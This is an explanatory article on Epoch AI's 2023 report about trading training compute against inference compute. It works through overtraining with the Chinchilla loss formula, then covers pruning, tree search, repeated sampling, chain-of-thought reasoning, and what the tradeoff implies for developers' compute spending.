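# Epoch's "Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference" (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023)

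## What the report asked, and how overtraining shows the exchange

*Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* is a report by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It was published on July 28, 2023. An AI developer uses computing power, or compute, once to train a model and again every time the finished model performs a task, which is called inference. Within limits, the developer can use more compute for one and less for the other and still get the same performance. The report estimates how far this tradeoff can go and how much more of one kind of compute is needed to save a given amount of the other.

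Villalobos and Atkinson concluded that each technique they studied reduces either training or inference compute by about one order of magnitude (OOM, a factor of ten) while increasing the other by somewhat more than one OOM. Combining techniques can save up to about 2 to 3 OOM. They offered these figures as rules of thumb because the results varied considerably between techniques and tasks.

Four of the report's five techniques (pruning, tree search, repeated sampling and chain-of-thought prompting) alter a model after training or change how it runs. The fifth, overtraining, changes the training itself by using a smaller model and more data than would minimise training compute. Overtraining is a good first example because anyone can work out the exchange with a published formula and a calculator.

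### Counting the compute

A language model processes text in tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Training and inference compute are both measured in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. Processing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so running a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token. Training requires about three times as much compute per token because it adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes twice as much compute as the forward pass. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP.

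One example is Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues introduced in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By these formulas, training it took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and processing each token takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP.

That second number is the compute used for a single inference. Lifetime inference compute is that number multiplied by the number of tokens the model ever handles, and it is often far more than the training compute. Overtraining reduces the compute needed per token. Whether that saving exceeds the extra training compute depends on how many tokens the developer expects to serve.

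Villalobos and Atkinson give the rule that a single inference, meaning one pass for one token, takes close to the square root of the number of FLOP used in training. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and the square root of that is 5.5 × 10¹¹. Each GPT-3 inference takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the rule is correct to within a factor of two.

The rule works when developers keep the ratio r of training tokens D to parameters N steady. Training compute is then 6rN² and compute per inference is 2N, so training compute grows as the square of inference compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) traces the steady ratio to two nearly equal exponents in the formula used in the next pages. The rule's accuracy depends on r. It works well at GPT-3's ratio of 1.7 tokens per parameter, but it overstates the compute per inference by a factor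 of about 5 at Chinchilla's ratio of 20, and by about 25 at a ratio of 400, which is ordinary for recent models. Villalobos and Atkinson warned of "significant variability", and overtraining is one large source of it.

### Curves of constant performance

Suppose we fix a level of performance and plot every combination of training compute and inference compute that reaches it, with both axes in orders of magnitude (OOM). The slope of this constant-performance curve at each point gives an exchange rate c, the number of OOM of inference compute that can replace one OOM of training compute. If c is 1, a model trained with ten times more compute needs a tenth as much inference compute to reach the same performance. If c is 0.5, it needs about a third as much.

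The curve is roughly L-shaped, with the useful trades around the bend, because neither kind of compute can fully replace the other. More data improves a small model only up to a limit set by its size, so at some point further training barely reduces inference compute. At the other end of the curve, making the model bigger stops saving training compute.

Villalobos and Atkinson mark off the bend as a span of efficient exchange, where a developer can swap either kind of compute for the other at a marginal rate better than 6 to 1, so c lies between 1/6 and 6. The cutoff of 6 is a convention, and a developer whose lifetime inference bill was more than six times its training bill would still save money by going past the training-heavy end of that span.

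### Overtraining through the Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann's team trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to their loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. With their constants the formula is:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of data. The report uses equal loss as a proxy for equal performance.

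What follows is a recalculation from these constants; Villalobos and Atkinson do not print the steps.

The starting point is the model that reaches a given loss with the least training compute, 6ND. For this model, 0.34 times the size penalty equals 0.28 times the data penalty, so the size penalty makes up 45.2% of the reducible loss (everything above 1.69) and the data penalty 54.8%.

Making the model 6.47 times smaller (0.8 OOM) multiplies the size penalty by 6.47^0.34, or 1.89, so it takes up 85.2% of the same reducible loss. That leaves 14.8% for the data penalty, which has to shrink by a factor of 3.7. Since that penalty falls only as the 0.28 power of the data, the developer needs 3.7^(1/0.28), or about 108, times as much data. Training compute depends on parameters times tokens, so it rises by 108 / 6.47, or about 17 times (1.2 OOM). At this point, the marginal rate reaches 6 to 1.

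The same steps give the rest of the curve:

| How many times smaller than the optimum | Training data | Training compute | OOM of training per further OOM of inference saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4× | 1.2× | 0.6 |
| 3.2 | 6.2× | 1.9× | 1.5 |
| 4 | 12× | 2.9× | 2.2 |
| 6.47 | 108× | 17× | 6 |
| 8 | 807× | 101× | 12 |
| 10 | about 850,000× | about 85,000× | about 99 |

The first halving cuts inference compute in half and raises training compute by only a fifth. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, use the same constants and give an example that can be used as a check. They replace a 30-billion-parameter model with a 13.6-billion one, 2.2 times smaller, and find that it needs 2.84 times the data, compared with 2.86 using the steps above.

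The report's summary table, which Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reprints, lists overtraining as "varying scaling policy" and gives it a span of 1.2 OOM in training and 0.7 in inference. The training figure matches, but the inference figure is 0.7 instead of 0.8, apparently because the span is cut off at both ends. At the optimum, making the model slightly smaller takes almost no extra training compute, so a developer going the other way would use an enormous amount of inference compute to save a trivial amount in training. The exchange rate falls within 6 to 1 only once the model is about 1.27 times smaller than the optimum. Measured from there to the far cutoff, the span is 1.21 OOM of training and 0.71 of inference, which round to the table's figures. Averaged over the span, c is about 0.6.

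Villalobos and Atkinson also give a rounder example, in which a developer matches Chinchilla by using 2 OOM more training compute to save 1 OOM of inference compute. On the formula's curve, 2 OOM of extra training saves 0.9 OOM of inference, the row for a model 8 times smaller. The two figures describe the same curve, and the rounder one lies beyond the cutoff. It is a poor place to stop because going from 1.2 to 2 OOM of extra training reduces inference compute by only about a fifth.

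### The limit on shrinking a model

The last row of the table is close to the limit on how small a model can be and still reach the same loss. Once a model is 10.4 times smaller than the optimum, its size penalty alone uses up the entire reducible loss, so the data penalty would have to be zero, which no finite amount of data can achieve. A model 12 times smaller would never reach that loss, however long it trained, although its own loss would keep falling.

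The table lists the effect of scale on the overtraining span as "None" because the calculation uses only the shares of the two penalties at the optimum, which depend only on the exponents. The size of the starting model and the constants 406.4 and 410.7 drop out, so a model with a billion parameters has the same span and the same wall as one with a trillion.

Scale does affect whether developers can find enough data. If we treat Chinchilla as the optimum, the far end of its span is a model with about 11 billion parameters trained on 150 trillion tokens. The largest training set in the *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, one person's list of flagship open-weight models, is that of Meta's Llama 4 Scout, with roughly 40 trillion tokens. Developers of large models may well run short of text before they reach the 6-to-1 cutoff.

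### How far to trust the formula

A model at the far end of the span would have about 14,000 training tokens per parameter, again assuming an optimum of 20. Almost all of Hoffmann's runs used less than about 100 tokens per parameter. The span therefore depends on extrapolating far beyond those runs, and there are reasons to be wary of that.

The constants in the published formula do not fit Chinchilla very well. According to the formula, the model that reaches Chinchilla's loss with the least training compute has about 30 billion parameters and trains on 2.7 trillion tokens, or about 90 tokens per parameter instead of 20. If we start from the real 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, the formula implies that a model a tenth of the size needs only 2.8 times the training compute to reach the same loss. The 2-for-1 example works only if Chinchilla counts as optimal. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling*,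 a later attempt to replicate the fit, also found the published estimates inconsistent with the policy that Hoffmann's team used for Chinchilla. Starting from the fitted optimum, as above, removes the two large constants from the calculation, but errors in the exponents still affect the result.

To study overtraining, Sardana's team trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, using between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. Only the 150-million-parameter model reached 10,000. The team stopped at 1,000 or below for the larger models because it lacked the compute to go further. Loss kept falling as tokens per parameter increased, and average scores on a broad set of benchmarks closely tracked loss. Up to 500 tokens per parameter, each extra FLOP reduced loss about as efficiently as it did at Chinchilla's ratio.

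They took the absence of a plateau as evidence against a critical size, an earlier conjecture by Harm de Vries that a model below about 30% of the optimal size can never match the optimal one. This would put the wall at about 3 times smaller than the optimal size, instead of 10 times. But the absence of a plateau isn't evidence against a wall, at least if the Chinchilla formula is roughly right. Under the formula, loss keeps falling with more training at every model size, yet a model that is too small never reaches the optimal one's loss. A very small model that did reach a larger one's loss would settle the matter.

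Their more worrying result concerns the fitting. When they fitted the formula only to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, it overstated the value of extra data at higher ratios. We can see how much this matters by repeating the span calculation with other published exponents, including those from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which forces the two to be equal:

| Fit | Exponents (size, data) | Times smaller at the 6-to-1 cutoff | Training compute there | Wall, times smaller |
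|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34, 0.28 | 6.5 | 17× | 10 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353, 0.353 | 4.9 | 10× | 7 |
| Sardana and colleagues, up to 100 tokens per parameter | 0.08, 0.13 | about 140 | about 1,100× | about 400 |
| Sardana and colleagues, all runs | 0.18, 0.24 | 13 | 39× | 22 |

The third row gives far too wide a span, and adding the overtrained runs corrects most of the excess. This is the overstatement that Sardana's team warn about. But their fit to all the runs still gives a wider span than the report's, about 0.95 OOM of inference for 1.6 OOM of training between the two cutoffs, so it doesn't show that the report's 0.7 is too high. None of their curves fitted the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well, and their data and architecture differed from Hoffmann's. The span plausibly lies between 0.6 OOM of inference, from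 the fit with equal exponents, and 0.95, though the training compute needed at the far end is quite uncertain.

Later work finds smaller errors in the same direction. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted two extensions of the Chinchilla formula to 85 models at ordinary ratios, then trained 21 overtrained models to test the predictions. Both extensions somewhat overestimated performance, with a relative error of 2.8% for the one that predicts loss and 8.4% for the one that predicts accuracy. But all of these models had fewer than a billion parameters. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula's predictions get worse as the compute gap between the fitted and predicted models widens, which is a problem for anyone applying it to frontier models.

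### Where released models now sit

In 2023 the report's table described current models as using "minimal training compute", meaning that developers had not yet overtrained them. Some earlier models were undertrained. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher at about 1 to 2 tokens per parameter, far too little data for their size. Such a model takes more compute than necessary both to train and to run, so its developer has not traded one for the other.

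Developers have since trained models on much more data relative to their size. In an August 2025 finding listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman reported that the ratio of training data to active parameters in models with downloadable weights had grown 3.1 times a year since 2022. Many new models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and the compute needed to run them depends on that active fraction. Recent models had 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter* lists 214 for Llama 3-70B, 400 per active parameter for DeepSeek-V3 and 484 for Kimi K2. The *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, updated in February 2026, lists 1,125 for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and its entry for Zhipu's GLM-5 works out at about 710 per active parameter.

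On the formula's curve, 20 times the optimal ratio corresponds to a model 3.2 times smaller than the optimum, trained with about 1.9 times the compute. This estimate is rough because Hoffmann's team fitted the curve to models that use all their parameters on every token. If it is about right, developers have already made the inference savings that require little extra training compute. They could halve inference compute once more before reaching the 6-to-1 cutoff, but that would multiply their training compute by between eight and nine.

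## Pruning, search, repeated sampling and chain of thought

Pruning, like overtraining, uses more training compute to save inference compute. Tree search, repeated sampling and chain-of-thought prompting go the other way: the developer spends more compute on each task and can get by with a model that took less compute to train. The report's summary table, as Epoch AI reprints it, gives these figures for the four techniques:

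| Technique | Span in training | Span in inference | Effect of increasing scale | How models were used in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | about 1 OOM | about 1 OOM | Span grows slightly, and extra training compute saves more | As little training compute as possible |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 1.6 OOM | 1.6 OOM | Span suddenly approaches 0 near perfect performance | Mixed |
| Repeated sampling with cheap verification | 3 OOM | 6 OOM | Span grows | As little inference compute as possible |
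| Repeated sampling with expensive verification | 1 OOM | 1.45 OOM | Span stays the same | As little inference compute as possible |
| Chain of thought | Not available | Not available | Unknown | As little inference compute as possible |

### Pruning

Pruning deletes parameters from a trained network, typically those closest to zero, and then trains the rest a little longer to recover lost performance. Since inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, removing half the parameters roughly halves inference compute, provided the hardware can skip the deleted ones.

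A pruned model usually performs somewhat worse than the original. To cut inference compute without losing performance, a developer therefore has to use extra training compute to produce a better model, then prune that one. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that about ten times more training compute can reduce inference compute tenfold this way.

Villalobos and Atkinson found that the inference span of pruning grows by only about 0.08 orders of magnitude (OOM) for each OOM of training compute, so a model with 100 times the training compute has a span about 1.4 times wider. The ratio of inference compute saved to training compute added, both in OOM, improves much faster, rising by 0.5 for each OOM of scale. If the ratio starts at 1, it reaches 2 after a hundredfold increase in scale, and the developer could then cut inference compute by a factor of 14 by increasing training compute by a factor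 of about 4. If this trend continues, pruning would be a much better tradeoff than overtraining for large models.

Pruning follows regular patterns. Rosenfeld, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Predictability of Pruning Across Scales*, showed that the error of pruned image classifiers follows a formula in which width, depth and the share of parameters kept can substitute for one another. Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, found similar regularities in ten language models with 1.3 to 30 billion parameters and one mixture-of-experts model. Their formulas predict a pruned model's performance from its original performance and the share of parameters removed, with an average error below 7%. They also found thresholds beyond which further training cannot repair the damage, so pruning has a limit, as overtraining does.

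Some of the saving may not need any extra training compute. *The Journey Matters* (2025) describes training runs that start with more parameters than the final model and remove them gradually. The average number of parameters during training determines the model's quality, while the final number determines its inference compute. Within the sizes and schedules tested, this produced a smaller final model than ordinary training, with the same loss and the same training compute. A developer who trains in the ordinary way and prunes afterwards is then using extra training compute for a saving that was partly available without it.

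### Monte Carlo tree search

Programs that play board games use Monte Carlo tree search to look ahead. A neural network rates the possible moves and estimates who is winning. The search follows the promising moves, runs the network on the resulting positions, and builds a tree of possible continuations. Each position in the tree, called a node, takes about one run of the network, so a larger tree means more inference compute per move. With a single node, the program just plays the move the network rates highest.

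Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how this search trades off against training. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. The training method was AlphaZero, in which a program learns a game entirely by playing against itself. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, with larger boards making the game harder, and the networks ranged from one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training, played about 700 million games between them, and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system chess players use. Jones set the rating of a program that plays these boards perfectly at zero, the top of the scale.

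Every search during training used 64 nodes. Jones tested snapshots on the 9×9 board with trees of 1 to 512 nodes. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the test-time compute needed for the same Elo by a factor of about 15, down to a minimum of one node. The exchange rate c is therefore about 1.2 OOM of inference per OOM of training, close to the average of 1 in the report's table.

Jones had thought of test-time compute as much smaller than training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones suggests the substitution works because search has a far smaller task: it only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to improve the network's play in every position it might meet. But the result of a search is useful only once, so the program must search again at every move.

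The span shrinks to zero near perfect play, probably because each snapshot's Elo levels off as its search tree grows. A weak network that levels off below the target can't reach it with any amount of search, and a network that already plays perfectly gains nothing from searching.

These networks were tiny, and their largest training runs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, millions of times less than Chinchilla's. A board game also has exact rules, so the program knows what position each move leads to. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that tree search mostly helps with tasks that break down into steps, such as sequential reasoning.

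### Repeated sampling

A developer can also have a model answer the same question many times and choose among the answers. This works only if at least one answer is right and the developer has a way to pick it out.

The table's row for expensive verification is based on AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, described in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022). The researchers generated up to a million programs per problem but submitted at most ten, because contests penalise wrong submissions. They first ran every program on the few example tests in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99%. Thousands often remained, so they grouped these by their behaviour on new inputs and submitted one from each of the largest groups, since correct programs tend to behave more alike than wrong ones.

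The largest AlphaCode model solved 21.0% of the problems in a validation set with a thousand samples per problem, and 34.2% with a million. The first two tenfold increases in samples each added 5 to 6 percentage points, but the third added only 2.4. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that a developer could match AlphaCode with a tenth of the training compute by using about 28 times as much inference compute (1.45 orders of magnitude).

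When answers are easy to verify, the number of submissions is not limited. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries. About 23,000 tries then give a 90% chance of at least one correct answer, and a test suite or proof checker will find it. Without a checker, the correct answer is lost among thousands of wrong ones. This is why the table gives spans of 3 OOM in training and 6 in inference for tasks that are easy to verify. On average, saving one OOM of training takes 2 OOM of inference, which is worse than the 1.45 for tasks that are hard to verify, but the developer can continue the trade over a much larger range.

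Villalobos and Atkinson also estimate that both spans grow by 0.75 OOM for each OOM of training compute. They warn that they are "extrapolating over many orders of magnitude" and that readers should be sceptical of the result.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, later tested sampling more widely. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, with up to 10,000 samples per problem. On most tasks, coverage kept rising across this range. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with automatic tests, coverage for an open model from DeepSeek rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

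Their results also allow a rough calculation of c. They fitted coverage with the formula exp(a·k^b), where k is the number of samples and a and b are negative constants. On the programming problems that Li's team had collected, a is −3.88 for Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and −2.52 for the 70-billion-parameter version, and b is −0.11 for both. The smaller model therefore needs (3.88/2.52)^(1/0.11), or about 50, times as many samples to reach the same coverage. Each of its samples takes about a ninth of the compute, so it uses about six times as much inference compute in total. If both models trained on the same amount of text, the smaller one also took about a ninth of the training compute, which makes c about 0.8.

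This is a better rate than either row of the table, partly because the smaller model is also more overtrained. The rate also varies a lot by task. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, about four samples from the smaller model match one from the larger by the same calculation. The smaller model then uses less compute for both training and inference, so there is no tradeoff.

Brown's team found that models from the same family have coverage curves of nearly the same shape, shifted along the sample axis. This is compatible with the earlier report by Li's team that larger models have steeper curves. The curve from Brown's formula is steepest at about 37% coverage, and AlphaCode's solve rates were below that, so a better model would be closer to the steepest part.

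Coverage equals accuracy only if something can recognise the correct answers. Brown and colleagues also tested selecting answers without an automatic check, using majority voting and reward models (models trained to score answers). On MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the smaller Llama model's coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but accuracy with the best of these methods rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Majority voting can't find a rare correct answer because it chooses the most common one. The gains from these methods ended at around 100 samples, or 2 OOM, which fits the short span in the table for expensive verification.

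Automatic checks can also be wrong. Brown's team found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave different results for the same program. Li's team found that in older sets of programming problems, at least 30% of the programs that passed every test were wrong. Sampling thousands of programs makes it more likely that at least one wrong program will pass.

A mathematical model in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives a similar result. In this model, drawing more answers works better than training on more data when the reward model is good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

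Current models can also revise an answer and submit it again, instead of starting from scratch. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual amount, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Repeated submissions helped on all five, even when the models weren't told whether each submission was correct. Telling them helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks.

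Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets. This fits the growing span in the table, but McFadyen and colleagues compared models by generation, and newer models differ in more than training compute.

### Chain of thought

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Every token of reasoning takes another pass through the model, so a longer chain uses more inference compute. Villalobos and Atkinson couldn't estimate a span because developers in 2023 either used the technique or didn't.

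OpenAI released the first reasoning model in late 2024. Developers train such models to reason at length, and many now have adjustable effort settings, so researchers can plot performance against the number of tokens. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) used this relationship to estimate the exchange rate again, with scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and training compute estimates from Epoch AI's database.

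Ruiloba Portilla sorted the models into half-OOM bands of training compute and averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use. On GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens over the whole benchmark to score 0.70, while those trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference at 1.4 OOM and concludes that it agrees with Villalobos and Atkinson, but the two token counts differ by a factor of about 14, which is 1.16 OOM.

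The figure also counts tokens instead of FLOP, and each token takes less compute to generate with a smaller model. If developers scaled model size and data together, ten times more training compute would mean a model about 3.2 times larger. Generating fourteen times more tokens with the smaller model would then take only about 4.5 times more compute, so c would be about 0.66. If the models in the two groups were the same size, c would be 1.16. The rate is even more uncertain because two models from bands one OOM apart can differ by 0.5 to 1.5 OOM in training compute.

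Release dates also complicate the comparison, because models improved between releases for reasons other than training compute, including better data and better training for reasoning. If the models with more training compute were also newer, some of their advantage came from these improvements, and the comparison overstates how much inference compute it takes to replace training compute. If the models with less training compute were newer, the comparison understates that amount.

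OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b make a cleaner comparison because they came out on the same day. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train, but it uses only about 1.4 times as much per token, because it uses 5.1 billion parameters for each token and the smaller model uses 3.6 billion. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller model from the same increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, a test of how well models use tools while helping customers, the smaller model gained more from the increase.

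Each of these slopes comes from only two effort settings, so the exact ratios mean little. The comparison suggests that inference compute replaces training compute least effectively on harder tasks. Ruiloba Portilla suggests the opposite, because larger models gain more per token on those tasks. But the smaller model can catch up by reasoning for longer only if it gains from the extra tokens, and on SciCode it gained little.

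### Combining techniques

The inference compute for a task is roughly the compute per token, times the tokens per answer, times the number of answers. Overtraining and pruning both reduce the compute per token by reducing the number of parameters. A small overtrained model probably has fewer parameters that can be removed without hurting performance, so pruning it saves less. Search and repeated sampling change how many times the model runs, so their effects can multiply with those of overtraining, and savings measured in orders of magnitude can be added together.

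Villalobos and Atkinson checked that two techniques can give their full combined effect in at least some cases, so two savings of 1 order of magnitude (OOM) add up to 2 OOM, but they considered this a special case. They expected a third technique to add little because it would usually overlap with one of the first two, so they put the limit for combinations at about 2 to 3 OOM. They thought the combined span might reach 6 OOM or more when answers are easy to verify.

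Roberts and colleagues studied overtraining and repeated sampling together. Their formula for loss adds a term G/k^γ to the Chinchilla formula, where k is the number of samples and G and γ are constants. They fitted this formula and their accuracy formula to all 106 of their models. They then fixed a training budget of 6ND and an inference budget of 2Nk, and looked for the model size N, amount of training data D and number of samples k that performed best. With a fixed inference budget, halving the model size allows twice as many samples.

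Both formulas favoured much smaller models, trained on far more data and sampled many times. When the team compared actual models on equal budgets, the best overtrained model beat the Chinchilla-optimal one on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the missing last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters scored 49.9% and one with 455 million scored 27.3%. By the budget formulas, the smaller model had trained on about 115 billion tokens and had 27 tries per question, while the larger had trained on about 9 billion tokens and had two tries.

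On five of the other tasks, the model listed as Chinchilla-optimal had 901 million parameters and only about 5 training tokens per parameter. The ratio for LAMBADA was about 20, which makes it the fairer test. Smaller overtrained models also stayed ahead on the three tasks the team fine-tuned them for, although the best amount of overtraining was somewhat lower.

This supports the idea that overtraining and sampling work well together, since overtraining reduces the compute needed per sample and so allows more samples for the same compute. It doesn't test the limit of 2 to 3 orders of magnitude, because Roberts and colleagues compared performance at equal compute rather than compute at equal performance. They also counted a question as solved if any sample was right, which assumes a perfect way to check answers. Without one, the selection methods that Brown's team tested stopped improving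 at around 100 samples, and reducing the compute per sample would not raise that number.

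## What the exchange means for serving costs and the number of copies

Villalobos and Atkinson illustrate how much compute inference can take with the example of 300 million users who each send one query a day for a year, at 1,000 tokens per query. That comes to about 110 trillion tokens, each of which takes one forward pass. Training a model of GPT-3's size compute-optimally takes 3.5 trillion tokens, each of which takes as much compute as three forward passes. A year of inference therefore takes about ten times as much compute as training.

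This developer should overtrain, and the curve from the Chinchilla formula shows roughly how far. If compute-optimal training takes 1 unit of compute, a year of inference takes 10.4, for a total of 11.4. A model half the size takes 1.2 units to train and 5.2 to run, or 6.4 in total. A model 3.2 times smaller brings the total down to 5.2, which is close to the minimum. After that the total rises again. At the 6-to-1 cutoff, training alone takes 17 units, which is more than the developer would need for training and inference combined without overtraining.

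The cheapest model would be about 5 times smaller than the compute-optimal one with ten times as many queries, and 1.8 times smaller with a tenth as many. Heavier use always justifies more overtraining, but a hundredfold increase in use shrinks the best model by less than a factor of three.

### The cheapest split between training and inference

Ege Erdil made a more general argument in a 2024 Epoch AI article that reprints the report's summary table. Sam Altman had said that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models at the time were trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and training took three times as much compute per token as inference, so OpenAI seemed to be using similar amounts of compute for each. Erdil argued that we should expect this from a developer that keeps its total compute as low as possible.

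Suppose a developer uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) for training and 100 for inference, and c is 1. Increasing training compute tenfold cuts inference compute tenfold, so the developer uses 10 for each. Users get the same performance, and total compute falls from 101 zettaFLOP to 20.

The same reasoning works for any exchange rate. Let T be training compute and I be total inference compute. Adding x orders of magnitude to training removes cx from inference, so the total becomes:

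T × 10^x + I × 10^(−cx)

If the developer's split already minimizes this total, its derivative at x = 0 must be zero. That gives T = cI, so training's share of the total is c/(1 + c). At this split, 1% more training compute adds 0.01T and saves an equal amount, 0.01cI, on inference.

Training's share of compute should be 37% for overtraining, where c averages 0.58 over the span. It should be 50% when c is 1, and 59% when c is 1.45, the rate for repeated sampling with expensive verification. One kind of compute would exceed the other tenfold only if c were below 0.1 or above 10, and none of the rates in the report's table is that extreme.

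These are averages, however, and the formula needs the rate at the point where the developer actually is. On the overtraining curve, that rate gets worse as the model shrinks. Applying the formula to the 300-million-user example gives:

| Queries, compared with the example | Cheapest model, times smaller than the optimum | c at that point | Training's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 1.8 | 2.0 | 67% |
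| The same | 3.3 | 0.64 | 39% |
| Ten times | 5.1 | 0.29 | 22% |

So parity is only approximate, and it weakens as use grows. Erdil thought the argument was most likely to fail because developers might use up every known way of saving inference compute and still spend most of their compute on inference. New techniques could extend the range of the tradeoff. Erdil also set aside several smaller complications, such as the falling price of compute and the difficulty of predicting demand.

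The current split between training and inference compute also determines the cheapest way to improve a model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares scaling up each by a factor of ten. If inference dominates the total, ten times the training compute makes the whole project only about three times as expensive, because the model has about three times as many parameters to run. Ten times the inference compute per query makes it nearly ten times as expensive. If training dominates, extra inference adds little to the total cost and is cheaper than extra training.

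### Is there really a tradeoff?

One might object that there is no tradeoff, because developers choose how much inference compute to use after training. They can train the strongest model their chips allow, then sell both cheap and expensive ways of running it. On this view, the size of the largest available cluster determines training compute, regardless of the expected cost of inference.

But a company that expects its customers to use a quadrillion tokens before it releases its next model still has to divide its compute between training and serving. The best division depends on the number of users and the price they pay. Even if the model were trained on 40 trillion tokens, processing a quadrillion for customers would take about eight times as much compute as training.

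The objection holds for reasoning length and the number of samples, which a developer can change for every query, but not for model size. Training fixes the number of parameters, which sets the minimum compute the model needs to process each token. A developer with a fixed training budget must still choose between training a larger model and training a smaller one on more data. Pruning can reduce the model's size later, but it lowers performance somewhat.

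### What companies spend

Villalobos and Atkinson cite an early measurement by Patterson and colleagues, who found that inference made up 60% of machine-learning compute at Google in three sampled weeks between 2019 and 2021. That is close to parity. For more recent years, Epoch AI has collected spending figures for Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai:

| Company and period | Research and development compute | Inference compute | R&D share of the two |
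|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Chinese figures come from stock-market filings. Those for Anthropic come from press reports, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative.

Anthropic's split looks nearly even, but research and development (R&D) includes much more than training the models a company releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. MiniMax's figure is especially uncertain because about 40% of its training spending went to one video model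 whose cost Denain and Wu had to estimate.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had already raised this problem in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, his review of GATE, Epoch's model of AI and the economy. He objected that GATE leaves out experiments, which he thought used more compute than either training or useful inference. The figures above support his view, at least in terms of spending.

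MiniMax spent about $32 million on final training runs and $38 million on inference. Z.ai spent about $23 million on final training runs and $9 million on inference. If Anthropic's final runs took the same share of R&D as OpenAI's, they cost about $0.4 billion, or 13% of what it spent on final runs and inference combined. These are rough estimates because the shares and the spending figures cover different periods.

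Experiments belong in T only if a larger final run requires more of them. Trial runs at increasing scale probably meet that condition, but basic research may cost the same whatever the size of the final run. Training's share for Anthropic therefore lies somewhere between 13% and 60%, depending on which experiments are counted. Erdil's formula is compatible with that whole range, which corresponds to values of c from about 0.15 to 1.5, so the spending figures are a weak test of his argument.

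Growth makes the comparison harder still. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year in 2025. The models it developed that year would serve many more customers the next, so comparing R&D and inference within one year understates inference. The 2025 split may also be out of date. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than the table gives for all of 2025.

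### Where FLOP misstates the cost of inference

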